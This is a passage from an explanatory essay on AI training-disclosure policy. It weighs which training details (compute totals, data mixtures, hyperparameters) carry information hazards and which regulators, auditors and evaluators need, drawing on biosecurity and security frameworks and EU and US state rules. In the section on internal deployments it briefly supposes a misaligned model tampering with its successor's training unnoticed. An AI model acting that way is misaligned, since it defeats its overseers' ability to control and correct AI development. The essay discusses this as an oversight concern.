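# Which AI Training Details Are Hazardous to Publish and Which Are Needed for Accountability

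## What a training run involves and what developers publish about it

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer repeatedly has the network predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A single training run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can use thousands of specialised chips for months.

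Companies that train frontier models now publish little about how they do it, citing competition and safety. The safety argument concerns information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. But the same details also have accountability value, which is how much they help an outsider make or check a decision about a developer or a model. For instance, a regulator whose rules start at a certain amount of training computation has to know how much was used to train a model.

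Each detail of a training run raises two questions: how much would publishing it help someone else build a comparable model or push rivals to race, and who needs it to make or check a decision? The details include a dozen or more quite different kinds of information, but a common view sorts them into just two groups. Aggregate figures are single totals, such as the amount of computation, text, chips or energy, and recipes are the choices that turn computation and data into a capable model. On this view, the totals are safe and useful to publish, while the recipes are hazardous and of little public use. That may well be right for most details.

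### The stages of a run

A developer starts by collecting data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how much developers disclose, distinguishes six sources: existing public datasets, web crawls, records of how customers use the company's own products, material licensed from publishers, new material from paid workers, and synthetic text from another model. The developer then filters out duplicates and junk and decides on the data mixture, meaning the shares of the remainder that should be code, books, ordinary web pages and so on. The sources, filters and mixture are all part of the recipe. The one obvious total from this stage is the size of the dataset, which developers count in tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

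Preparing the data can cost more than the final pretraining run. IBM told Stanford HAI's AI Index team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, as an example of what careful filtering can achieve. The model performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits data pruning, deduplication and curation alone, but the model also went through reinforcement learning, which probably contributed.

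The architecture is the layout of the network. Nearly all frontier language models are variants of the Transformer, a 2017 design in which the network interprets each token using the other tokens around it. The developer still has to choose the number and width of the layers, how they share information, and whether to split the network into "experts", only a few of which work on any one token. In a model with experts, the active parameters (those that process a given token) can be a small fraction of the total. The total and active parameter counts are aggregate figures, while the rest of the design is part of the recipe.

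A frontier run costs too much to repeat, so the developer trains small models first and extrapolates. These test runs settle the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how large each nudge is) and the batch size (how many tokens the network processes between nudges). They also produce a scaling-law fit, an equation that predicts how well the big model will do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one of the form

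L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, L is the model's final average error in predicting text, and c is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the equation to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made its prediction shortly after the main run began, and came very close to the final value. The report gives the form of the equation without the values of a, b and c, and its graph sets GPT-4's compute to 1, which hides the total. Small runs can add up, too: IBM spent as much on hyperparameter searches as on the final pretraining run.

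Pretraining is the long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. According to Stanford HAI, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days. Engineers watch the pretraining loss, the average error on text held out from training, for signs of trouble. Most of the familiar totals (chips, days, energy and compute) come from this stage, as does utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Keeping thousands of chips busy at once is difficult engineering, and the methods for doing it are part of the recipe.

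A pretrained model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts an answer or a task, and the developer rewards good attempts, which makes similar behaviour more likely. For GPT-4, the rewards came from human judgements of its answers, and OpenAI found that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions with and without this stage. RL now has a much larger role, and developers use it to train models on long problems in mathematics and programming. The compute used for RL is a total, while the tasks, the scoring of attempts and the training method are part of the recipe.

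| Stage | Aggregate figures | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and filtering data | Tokens in the dataset | Sources, filters, data mixture |
| Choosing an architecture | Total and active parameters | Layers, attention, arrangement of experts |
| Small test runs | Compute spent on experiments | Hyperparameters, scaling-law fits |
| Pretraining | Training compute, chips, duration, energy, final loss | Order of the data, methods for running many chips together |
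| Reinforcement learning | Compute spent on this stage, number of tasks | Tasks, rewards, training method |

The sorting is provisional, and some items don't fit it neatly. Final loss reflects how good the recipe was, and utilization measures engineering skill, although both are single numbers that look like totals.

### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. For pretraining, a simple rule gives the total:

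training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the network makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. The backward pass adds 4 more because it takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, one to carry the error back through the layers and one to find the adjustment for each parameter. For a model with experts, the formula uses the number of active parameters.

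For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% utilization, the chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in 1.5 million seconds, a little over 17 days. An outsider who knows the number and speed of the chips and the length of the run, and can guess the utilization, can use the same figures to estimate the total compute.

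The research group Epoch AI, whose database of notable models most analysts rely on, uses both methods. When neither is possible, Epoch infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, according to Stanford HAI. Bachler (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that these indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

The rule leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also fits RL badly, because the model spends much of its compute generating attempts. "Training compute" is also defined in different ways. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart drawn from Epoch's database, defines it as pretraining plus fine-tuning, the further training that follows. Wan and colleagues ask companies for two numbers, one for the final run and one that includes research and experiments. These can differ greatly,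 so published figures are hard to compare unless developers say what each one covers.

### How disclosure shrank

The best-known refusal to publish training details is in OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI said that the model was a Transformer, that the training data were partly public and partly licensed, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback followed pretraining. It gave no further details about the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI did not say which details it thought dangerous and which it thought merely valuable to a competitor, though outsiders would most want to know this. It did promise further details to third parties who could advise on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

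The Transparency Index, which began later that year, is the fullest measure of disclosure since then. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 indicators, giving a point for each one on which the company discloses enough about its flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, including most of the details in the table above. Another 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. Of the 13 companies covered, seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two members of the team scored every item independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results.

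The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, lists training data and training compute among four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. The average company earned 15% of the points for disclosing the properties of its data (size, languages, subject matter, outside access, replicability), and eight of the 13 earned none. The average for compute was 26%. Nine companies named their hardware provider, which is easy to disclose, but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the compute used in the final training run.

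Roughly half of the 13 developers outlined the recipe by describing the stages of training and the purpose of each, but only two published the most basic total. This is not what the common view would suggest. Google's explanation is that totals, in combination, could reveal parts of the recipe.

Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends mainly on each company's choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. This is partly right, but IBM's model is small, and IBM probably has less to lose by describing it. They also note that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the most opaque developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 of the 34.

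The 17-point fall overstates the change. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and the team made several stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were also added, and all four scored in the bottom half. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, while IBM and Writer scored much higher. The published changes for these nine average out to a drop of five or six points, about a third of the 17-point fall.

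The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's project page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This matters for the scores because companies that fill in their own reports often reveal information that isn't in public documents.

Firmer evidence comes from companies that stopped publishing details they had previously published. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a dataset size of 1.2 trillion tokens, training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, and a range for energy use, but in 2025 it gave none of these. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but later reported a type of chip and 7.38 million chip-hours without the number of chips. The Index counts this as a step back, although chip-hours are enough to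 estimate compute by the hardware route.

No later edition of the Index had turned up by early December 2026, so its scores describe models that were current in May 2025. Newer sources also show developers withholding training details. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without training code. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had none. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, whose parameters can be downloaded, and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Ritchie's *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) found no company-reported compute figure for any of the leading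 models.

Some disclosure returned in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how the company divides its compute. In December, its chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That statement sets an upper limit for most of the models but gives no figure for any one of them, so a model under the limit could have taken 10^25 FLOP or nine times as much.

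## How to judge whether publishing a training detail is hazardous

Knowing Anthropic's upper limit on compute barely helps a rival build a model, but a full list of a model's hyperparameters might save it weeks of test runs. Most training details fall between these two. Biologists and computer security researchers have debated whether to publish dangerous findings for much longer than AI developers have, and their work provides most of a usable test. The test needs some changes because training details differ from viruses and software flaws in important ways.

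### How information does harm

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes several forms in which hazardous information travels, and five of them apply to training:

- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The nearest thing in training is a configuration file with every hyperparameter and the exact data mixture, which another developer could copy line by line.
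- An idea hazard needs no specifics. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all that a well-prepared team requires. In training, an example is the finding that RL on problems with checkable answers makes a model much better at reasoning.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Researchers publish more training methods than anyone can test at full scale, so a leading developer that named the one that worked in its largest run would spare rivals much of the search.
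- A template hazard comes from a way of working that others can imitate, such as the order in which a developer runs its small experiments and its rule for dropping an idea.
- A signaling hazard comes from what a statement shows about whoever makes it. A compute total shows how much a company is willing to spend, which may push rivals to spend more.

Signaling is hard to fit into the common view, because a published total can do harm this way without helping anyone build anything. Secrecy can also be a signal. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. A company that described everything except its RL method would therefore show rivals where to look.

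### How biology decides what to restrict

Biologists call legitimate work dual-use if its results could also do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that no clear line separates dangerous findings from safe ones, partly because the danger depends on who might use them. In 2001, for instance, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that mousepox virus with one added gene killed even vaccinated mice. Their paper might have helped someone alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. It also warned other scientists who might have made such a virus by accident, and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

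Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. This kept most other groups from working on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger was probably much smaller than the discoverers thought, and secrecy delayed the correction.

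Until recently, US policy on such research relied on lists. Under that policy (United States Government, 2024), an experiment counted as dual-use research of concern if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin, if experts could reasonably expect it to produce one of nine listed outcomes (such as easier transmission), and if someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. The institution then had to weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan for conducting and communicating the work.

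In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced this with a policy that has no list of pathogens. It covers research on any biological agent that could produce one of seven outcomes and have "significant negative societal consequences", which, as the policy defines them, can include an information hazard. The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks such an outcome or has a substantial risk of producing one. An independent body reviews research that only might produce one, and should answer within 90 days where practicable.

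The new policy leaves publication mostly to the journals. Editors "could consider" stricter review, and authors have to describe their precautions if a journal asks. According to the official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the government does not intend to impede publishing. The main control therefore comes before the experiment. This is sensible because, as Lewis and colleagues warn, a late attempt at secrecy tends to draw attention to the finding. They describe how a US advisory board recommended against publishing work on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals after one of the scientists had already presented it at a conference.

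An AI developer could likewise decide before a training run which results it will publish. The policy would not require this, because it operates through federal funding and does not cover most purely computational research.

### Attackers, defenders and rivals

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than it helps those trying to stop them. Biologists, by contrast, mostly ask how bad the misuse would be. The paper followed the argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. Both sides of that argument borrowed their ideas from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

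In their framework, publication helps attackers if they would not have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to apply it. It helps defenders under the same two conditions, but only if a fix also exists and is easy to distribute. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system, building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering knowledge helps defenders even less, because knowing how to design a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

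Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse can be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of openness, including the ability to hold laboratories to account.

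Their argument fits a paper on generating fake speech better than it fits a training detail, because a detail such as a learning rate can't be used directly to attack anyone. Someone would have to use it to build a dangerous model, and then someone would have to misuse that model or lose control of it. A detail could also do harm by speeding up a rival, if both companies responded by spending less time on safety. Any of these steps may not happen, so the hazard depends heavily on how capable the resulting model would be.

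Rival companies usually benefit most from a published training detail, since few others have thousands of chips. Most rivals want to sell a product, so "attacker" is the wrong word for them. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework to people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of its risks, which better describes a company in a race. Because rivals are competing for customers, some of a developer's losses from publishing don't harm anyone else. If a rival merely offers a similar model at a lower price, customers gain.

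A pathogen's genetic sequence stays dangerous for as long as the pathogen can infect people, and it may become more dangerous as DNA synthesis gets cheaper. A training recipe probably loses most of its value to a leading rival within months, because the leading developers keep replacing their methods. But it can remain useful for misuse much longer. As chips get cheaper, poorer groups become able to use an old recipe, and a copy of a model that was dangerous when new may still be dangerous after better models exist.

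### Six questions to ask of a detail

These arguments suggest a test, with the questions in roughly the order in which they can settle a case.

1. Do the likely recipients already know the detail, or could they easily find it? Only what publication adds counts. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could use it. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.
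2. Does it remove the recipient's bottleneck? Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and they add that information is especially dangerous when it can replace a resource the recipient lacks. A National Academies framework for synthetic biology, which *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes, also serves to identify bottlenecks. In AI the scarce resource is often compute, so methods that save compute deserve the most care.
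3. Who can use it? Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest gains in a "Goldilocks zone" of groups that are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. The zone moves with the type of information. A new insight helps strong laboratories that had not quite reached it, code helps weaker ones, and a finished model helps those that cannot afford to train their own.
4. How much time or compute does it save, compared with what the recipient would otherwise have done?
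5. How soon does it go stale? The answer may differ between a leading rival and a poorer group that will have enough chips in three years.
6. What can outsiders work out by combining it with other facts? A detail that is harmless alone may complete a calculation.

If every likely recipient already knows a detail, or none could use it even in a few years, the developer can publish it after checking the sixth question. Otherwise, the size of the saving matters most. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. That seems right for a discovery that might greatly reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. It is less convincing for routine details, where a mistake would probably just help a competitor move slightly faster.

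### The test applied to a data mixture

Suppose a developer is planning the run from the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. With the best published data mixture, the run needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 17 days on 10,000 chips. The developer tries 200 other mixtures on small models, each trained with a thousandth of that compute, and finds one that gives the same performance with 30% less compute. (The numbers are invented.) Should the developer publish the new mixture's exact proportions?

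Rivals do not know this mixture, but they could find a similar one by repeating the search. That would take 200 × 6 × 10^21 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three and a half days on the same chips.

Whether the mixture removes a bottleneck depends on who receives it. It would help a company that has plenty of chips but poor data. A university group with 100 chips would need almost five years to complete the run with the published mixture and more than three with the new one, so the run would still be impractical. The mixture would be useful to organisations with thousands of chips and a similar collection of text to apply the shares to, mostly AI companies and perhaps a few governments.

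A rival that would have done the search anyway saves the three and a half days and some staff time. A rival that would never have done it saves 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five days, on every run of this size. If it keeps the same budget, it can train as though it had about 1.4 times as much compute (1/0.7). This advantage might last until the next model for a leading company, and somewhat longer for a follower.

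Readers can also combine published details. The new run needs only 7 trillion tokens. If the developer publishes that total and a code share of 30%, anyone can work out that the run used 2.1 trillion tokens of code. If there is less good public code than that, the developer must have repeated some of it, bought more or generated more with another model, so rivals learn a little more about the training recipe.

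This hazard is modest and matters mainly if one of those rivals is careless and close to building a dangerous model. Waiting a year to publish, or naming the sources without their shares, would remove most of it. But if the mixture had cut the compute needed tenfold, the university group could finish its run in under six months, and far more people could use the finding. Both cases involve a data mixture, so the type of detail does not determine how hazardous it is to publish.

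### When "safety" means commercial secrecy

Developers usually apply such a test to their own secrets, so they have an interest in the answer. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Keim raised a similar concern in biology, writing in a commentary on the botulinum case that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives" (quoted by Lewis and colleagues). OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy about GPT-4 but did not separate them, so nobody outside could check the safety claim.

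One fact can be both a trade secret and a hazard, so an owner's commercial motive for keeping it secret does not reduce the danger of publishing it. Bostrom calls a firm's risk of losing its advantage to a competitor an intellectual property hazard, and the risk that progress itself brings harmful capabilities, whoever has them, a development hazard. Publishing a method that halves the compute for a frontier model would involve both, because its owner would lose part of its lead and a less careful company could reach the same capabilities sooner.

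This reply is correct, but it covers fewer details than companies might like. The price a developer paid a publisher for its archive is a trade secret but not a hazard. A list of the documents that most improve a model's knowledge of pathogens has little commercial value but could be quite dangerous. A company that sincerely worries about hazards should be willing to say which of the six questions a withheld detail fails, and to show the detail in confidence to a regulator or an evaluator that sells no competing model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended an approach of "trust but verify", which is possible only if someone outside the company can examine its safety claims.

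### When several groups hold the same finding

Even a perfectly sincere developer may not be able to keep a finding secret, because others may have made it too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that well-meaning groups in this position will publish too often. Suppose N groups hold the same finding, and publishing it has a true value V to the world. Each group estimates V with some random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of them publishes by mistake is

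P = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single group makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four groups the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic group decides for everyone. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this explains why scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in the laboratory, since one scientist in 100 would have been enough.

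Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone publishes, although sharing may itself spread the finding. Each group can demand a larger expected benefit before publishing, assuming it is probably the most optimistic of them. In a version of the model where findings are as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two groups to 1 with four. The third remedy is to defer to a majority vote or an existing institution, as when a group of journals agreed to screen papers for findings that are easy to misuse.

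Critics think the danger is overstated. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse affects only agents who ignore what their own optimism implies, and that people wrongly apply it to all agents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that, historically, people who defied the majority were often right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle, though they suspect that people remember the successes of such defiance better than its failures.

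For training details, the larger problem with the model is its assumption that everyone acts for the common good. A company usually profits from keeping a valuable method secret, and that incentive probably prevents more publication than the curse causes. The curse matters more for those rewarded for publishing, such as academic researchers and developers that compete by being open.

The hazard also depends on how many companies already have the method. If ten have it, publishing tells them nothing new, so the first question of the test should be about everyone else. Publishing does almost no harm if only those ten could afford to use the method. If a thousand smaller groups could use it too, the ten have good reason to agree on a rule about publishing before the most optimistic company decides for all of them.

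The curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something that requires all of them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council. If developers agreed to publish comparable compute totals only if all of them took part, the company most worried about disclosure could stop all the others from publishing.

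## Which details regulators, auditors and forecasters need

The learning rate of a two-year-old model is probably harmless to publish, but no regulator would do anything differently after reading it. Accountability value therefore needs a test of its own:

1. Does the detail change a decision? Someone must be ready to act one way on one answer and another way on a different answer.
2. Can anyone check it? A figure that nobody can compare with records, hardware or other figures is only a company's word.
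3. Would a less revealing fact serve as well?

Suppose a rule applies above 10^25 FLOP and a company used 4.2 × 10^25. The regulator needs to know only that the total is above the threshold. But less revealing facts are usually harder to check, and the regulator can't check this one without the underlying figures. The obvious solution is to tell the public only that the total is above the threshold and show an inspector the exact figures in confidence. Most of the laws and proposals that follow do some version of this.

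### What the European Union asks for

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the totals and recipes that providers of general-purpose models must document. The totals are parameters, data points, training compute, training time and energy. The recipes cover the architecture, the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, and how providers obtained, selected and cleaned the data. Providers of models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, must also document their evaluation results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing and fine-tuning.

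Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which turns the list into the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The form specifies who may see each item: the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body), the national authorities that supervise AI products, or the companies that build products on the model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
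|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key design features, in about 100 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Training stages and methods, in about 400 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training choices, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data and where they came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
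| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subject matter of the data, checks for unsuitable or biased sources | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size of the dataset | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Days and chip-days | One of four ranges | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
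| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |

The form protects exact totals more than outlines of the training recipe. A company that builds on a model learns roughly how the provider cleaned the data but is never told how much compute the training used. This makes sense, because information about the data is more useful for judging whether a model suits a particular product. The recipe items are also very coarse. A rival would learn nothing from the form's sample answer on training methods, which describes a standard optimiser, one pass over a large collection of text and ten passes over human preferences.

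Providers don't have to publish any of this. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires them to give the documentation to authorities on request, and requires the authorities to keep it confidential. Under the Commission's *Transparency Chapter* of the Code, a request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The chapter only encourages providers to consider publishing more. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Every provider must, however, publish a summary of the training content. EU law therefore nearly reverses the common view, since it makes an outline of one part of the recipe public and lets providers keep the totals confidential.

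The form can help the AI Office check a provider's compute figure. In an invented example, a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk line, and 450,000 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed those chips could have performed 3.9 × 10^25 operations, so the reported total implies 23% utilization. At a more typical 40%, the same chip-days would have produced about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the line. The provider may have used its chips inefficiently, but the AI Office would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

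The other way to estimate training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, works less well for a mixture-of-experts model because the form includes the total parameter count but not the active count. The AI Office would have to request the active count separately, which the Code allows if it is necessary.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice,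 and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies, including those that had not published a training-content summary, also received questions about copyright.

Apart from those summaries, nothing Virkkunen mentioned appears in the table. This suggests that a regulator's most urgent decisions depend more on safety practices than on training details. The evidence is weak, though, because the requests came only three weeks into enforcement and the Commission had already been talking closely with some providers.

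The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand much more than the form requires in a serious investigation. If the evaluation calls for it, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also tell the provider to switch off logging that would show what its evaluators are doing.

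### What American states ask for

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights and govern internal use. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, risk assessments and outside evaluations, and send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state.

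New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

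None of these duties covers data mixtures, hyperparameters or training methods. The closest requirement is in a separate California law, AB 2013, which makes developers post documentation about their training data. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) leaves that law in place.

More surprisingly, SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish compute either, although it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders therefore lack the figure they need to determine whether the law covers a particular model. Anthropic's December statement about its 2026 models used the same threshold, but didn't say which models fell below it. Saying whether each model exceeded the threshold would have been enough, and would have revealed almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

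### What outside evaluators can use

Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the test failed to bring it out, and information about training can help to tell these apart. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of disclosure about training data:

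- Minimal disclosure covers the topics and websites the company excluded, the dual-use topics it kept, and the areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training. It gives evaluators a rough idea of what the model may know, at little risk to the company.
- Substantial disclosure adds the share of the dataset that contains dual-use information, an estimate of how much got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and type of media. Evaluators can then predict what the model learned and aim their tests accordingly.
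- Comprehensive disclosure adds the full composition of the dataset, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the methods for generating synthetic data, and a controlled way to search the data. It gives evaluators the most to work with, but competitors could copy the curation methods and adversaries could exploit details of the safety training.

The comprehensive level includes most of the data recipe, so recipes are of some use to outsiders, but much of the recipe would not change an evaluator's conclusion. Someone testing for biological risk wants to know how much virology data remained after filtering. A low score is believable if very little remained, but if a lot did, the evaluator should try harder to elicit that knowledge. The share of code in the dataset doesn't affect this, and substantial disclosure is enough for this test.

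The exception is checking the company's estimate of what survived, which would require the evaluator to search the data. The evaluator could do this on the company's premises without learning the full mixture.

Charnock and colleagues based their levels on existing literature and discussions with experts. They did not run an experiment, so it is uncertain how much each level would improve an evaluation. They also note that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally carry knowledge from one developer to another. The precautions they suggest are routine in other industries and include accounts that expire, records of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms.

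Evaluators may be limited more by time than by information. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team could do little with a full description of the dataset. Evaluators also ask for information other than training data. For example, METR, an independent evaluation group, has requested data on pretraining loss.

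### Models that developers use themselves

A developer may use a model to write training code or generate data for the next model months before releasing it, and sometimes never releases it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and that the EU's Code calls for information on how a model has been used to develop others. Neither specifies which details to give.

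The proposed list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A developer would report how its internal models relate to its public ones and how the internal models score on tests of AI research and programming. It would also report what share of its internal inference (the computation spent running models rather than training them) these models use, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

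The common view doesn't cover the share of changes that a human reviews, because this share is neither a total for a training run nor part of its recipe. Yet it may be the most useful item on the list. If a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training, a regulator would want to know whether anyone would notice. A rival would gain very little from learning the share, because it doesn't reveal what the changes were.

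Publishing how a company allocates its compute is riskier. According to Charnock and colleagues, it could reveal the company's research strategy, and news of a shift towards internal use could push competitors to automate their own research faster. They suggest publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders under confidentiality agreements.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make this kind of reporting compulsory. Developers would tell the federal government every quarter how far they have automated their own research, and report again whenever something material changed. The public would see an annual report that combines the companies' information. The plan is still a proposal. The trade press covered it in October, in DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms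 to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

Because there are only four or five companies at the frontier, rather than dozens, each could subtract its own figures from a combined report and learn a good deal about the rest. To protect individual companies, the government would have to publish broad ranges.

### What forecasters have to guess

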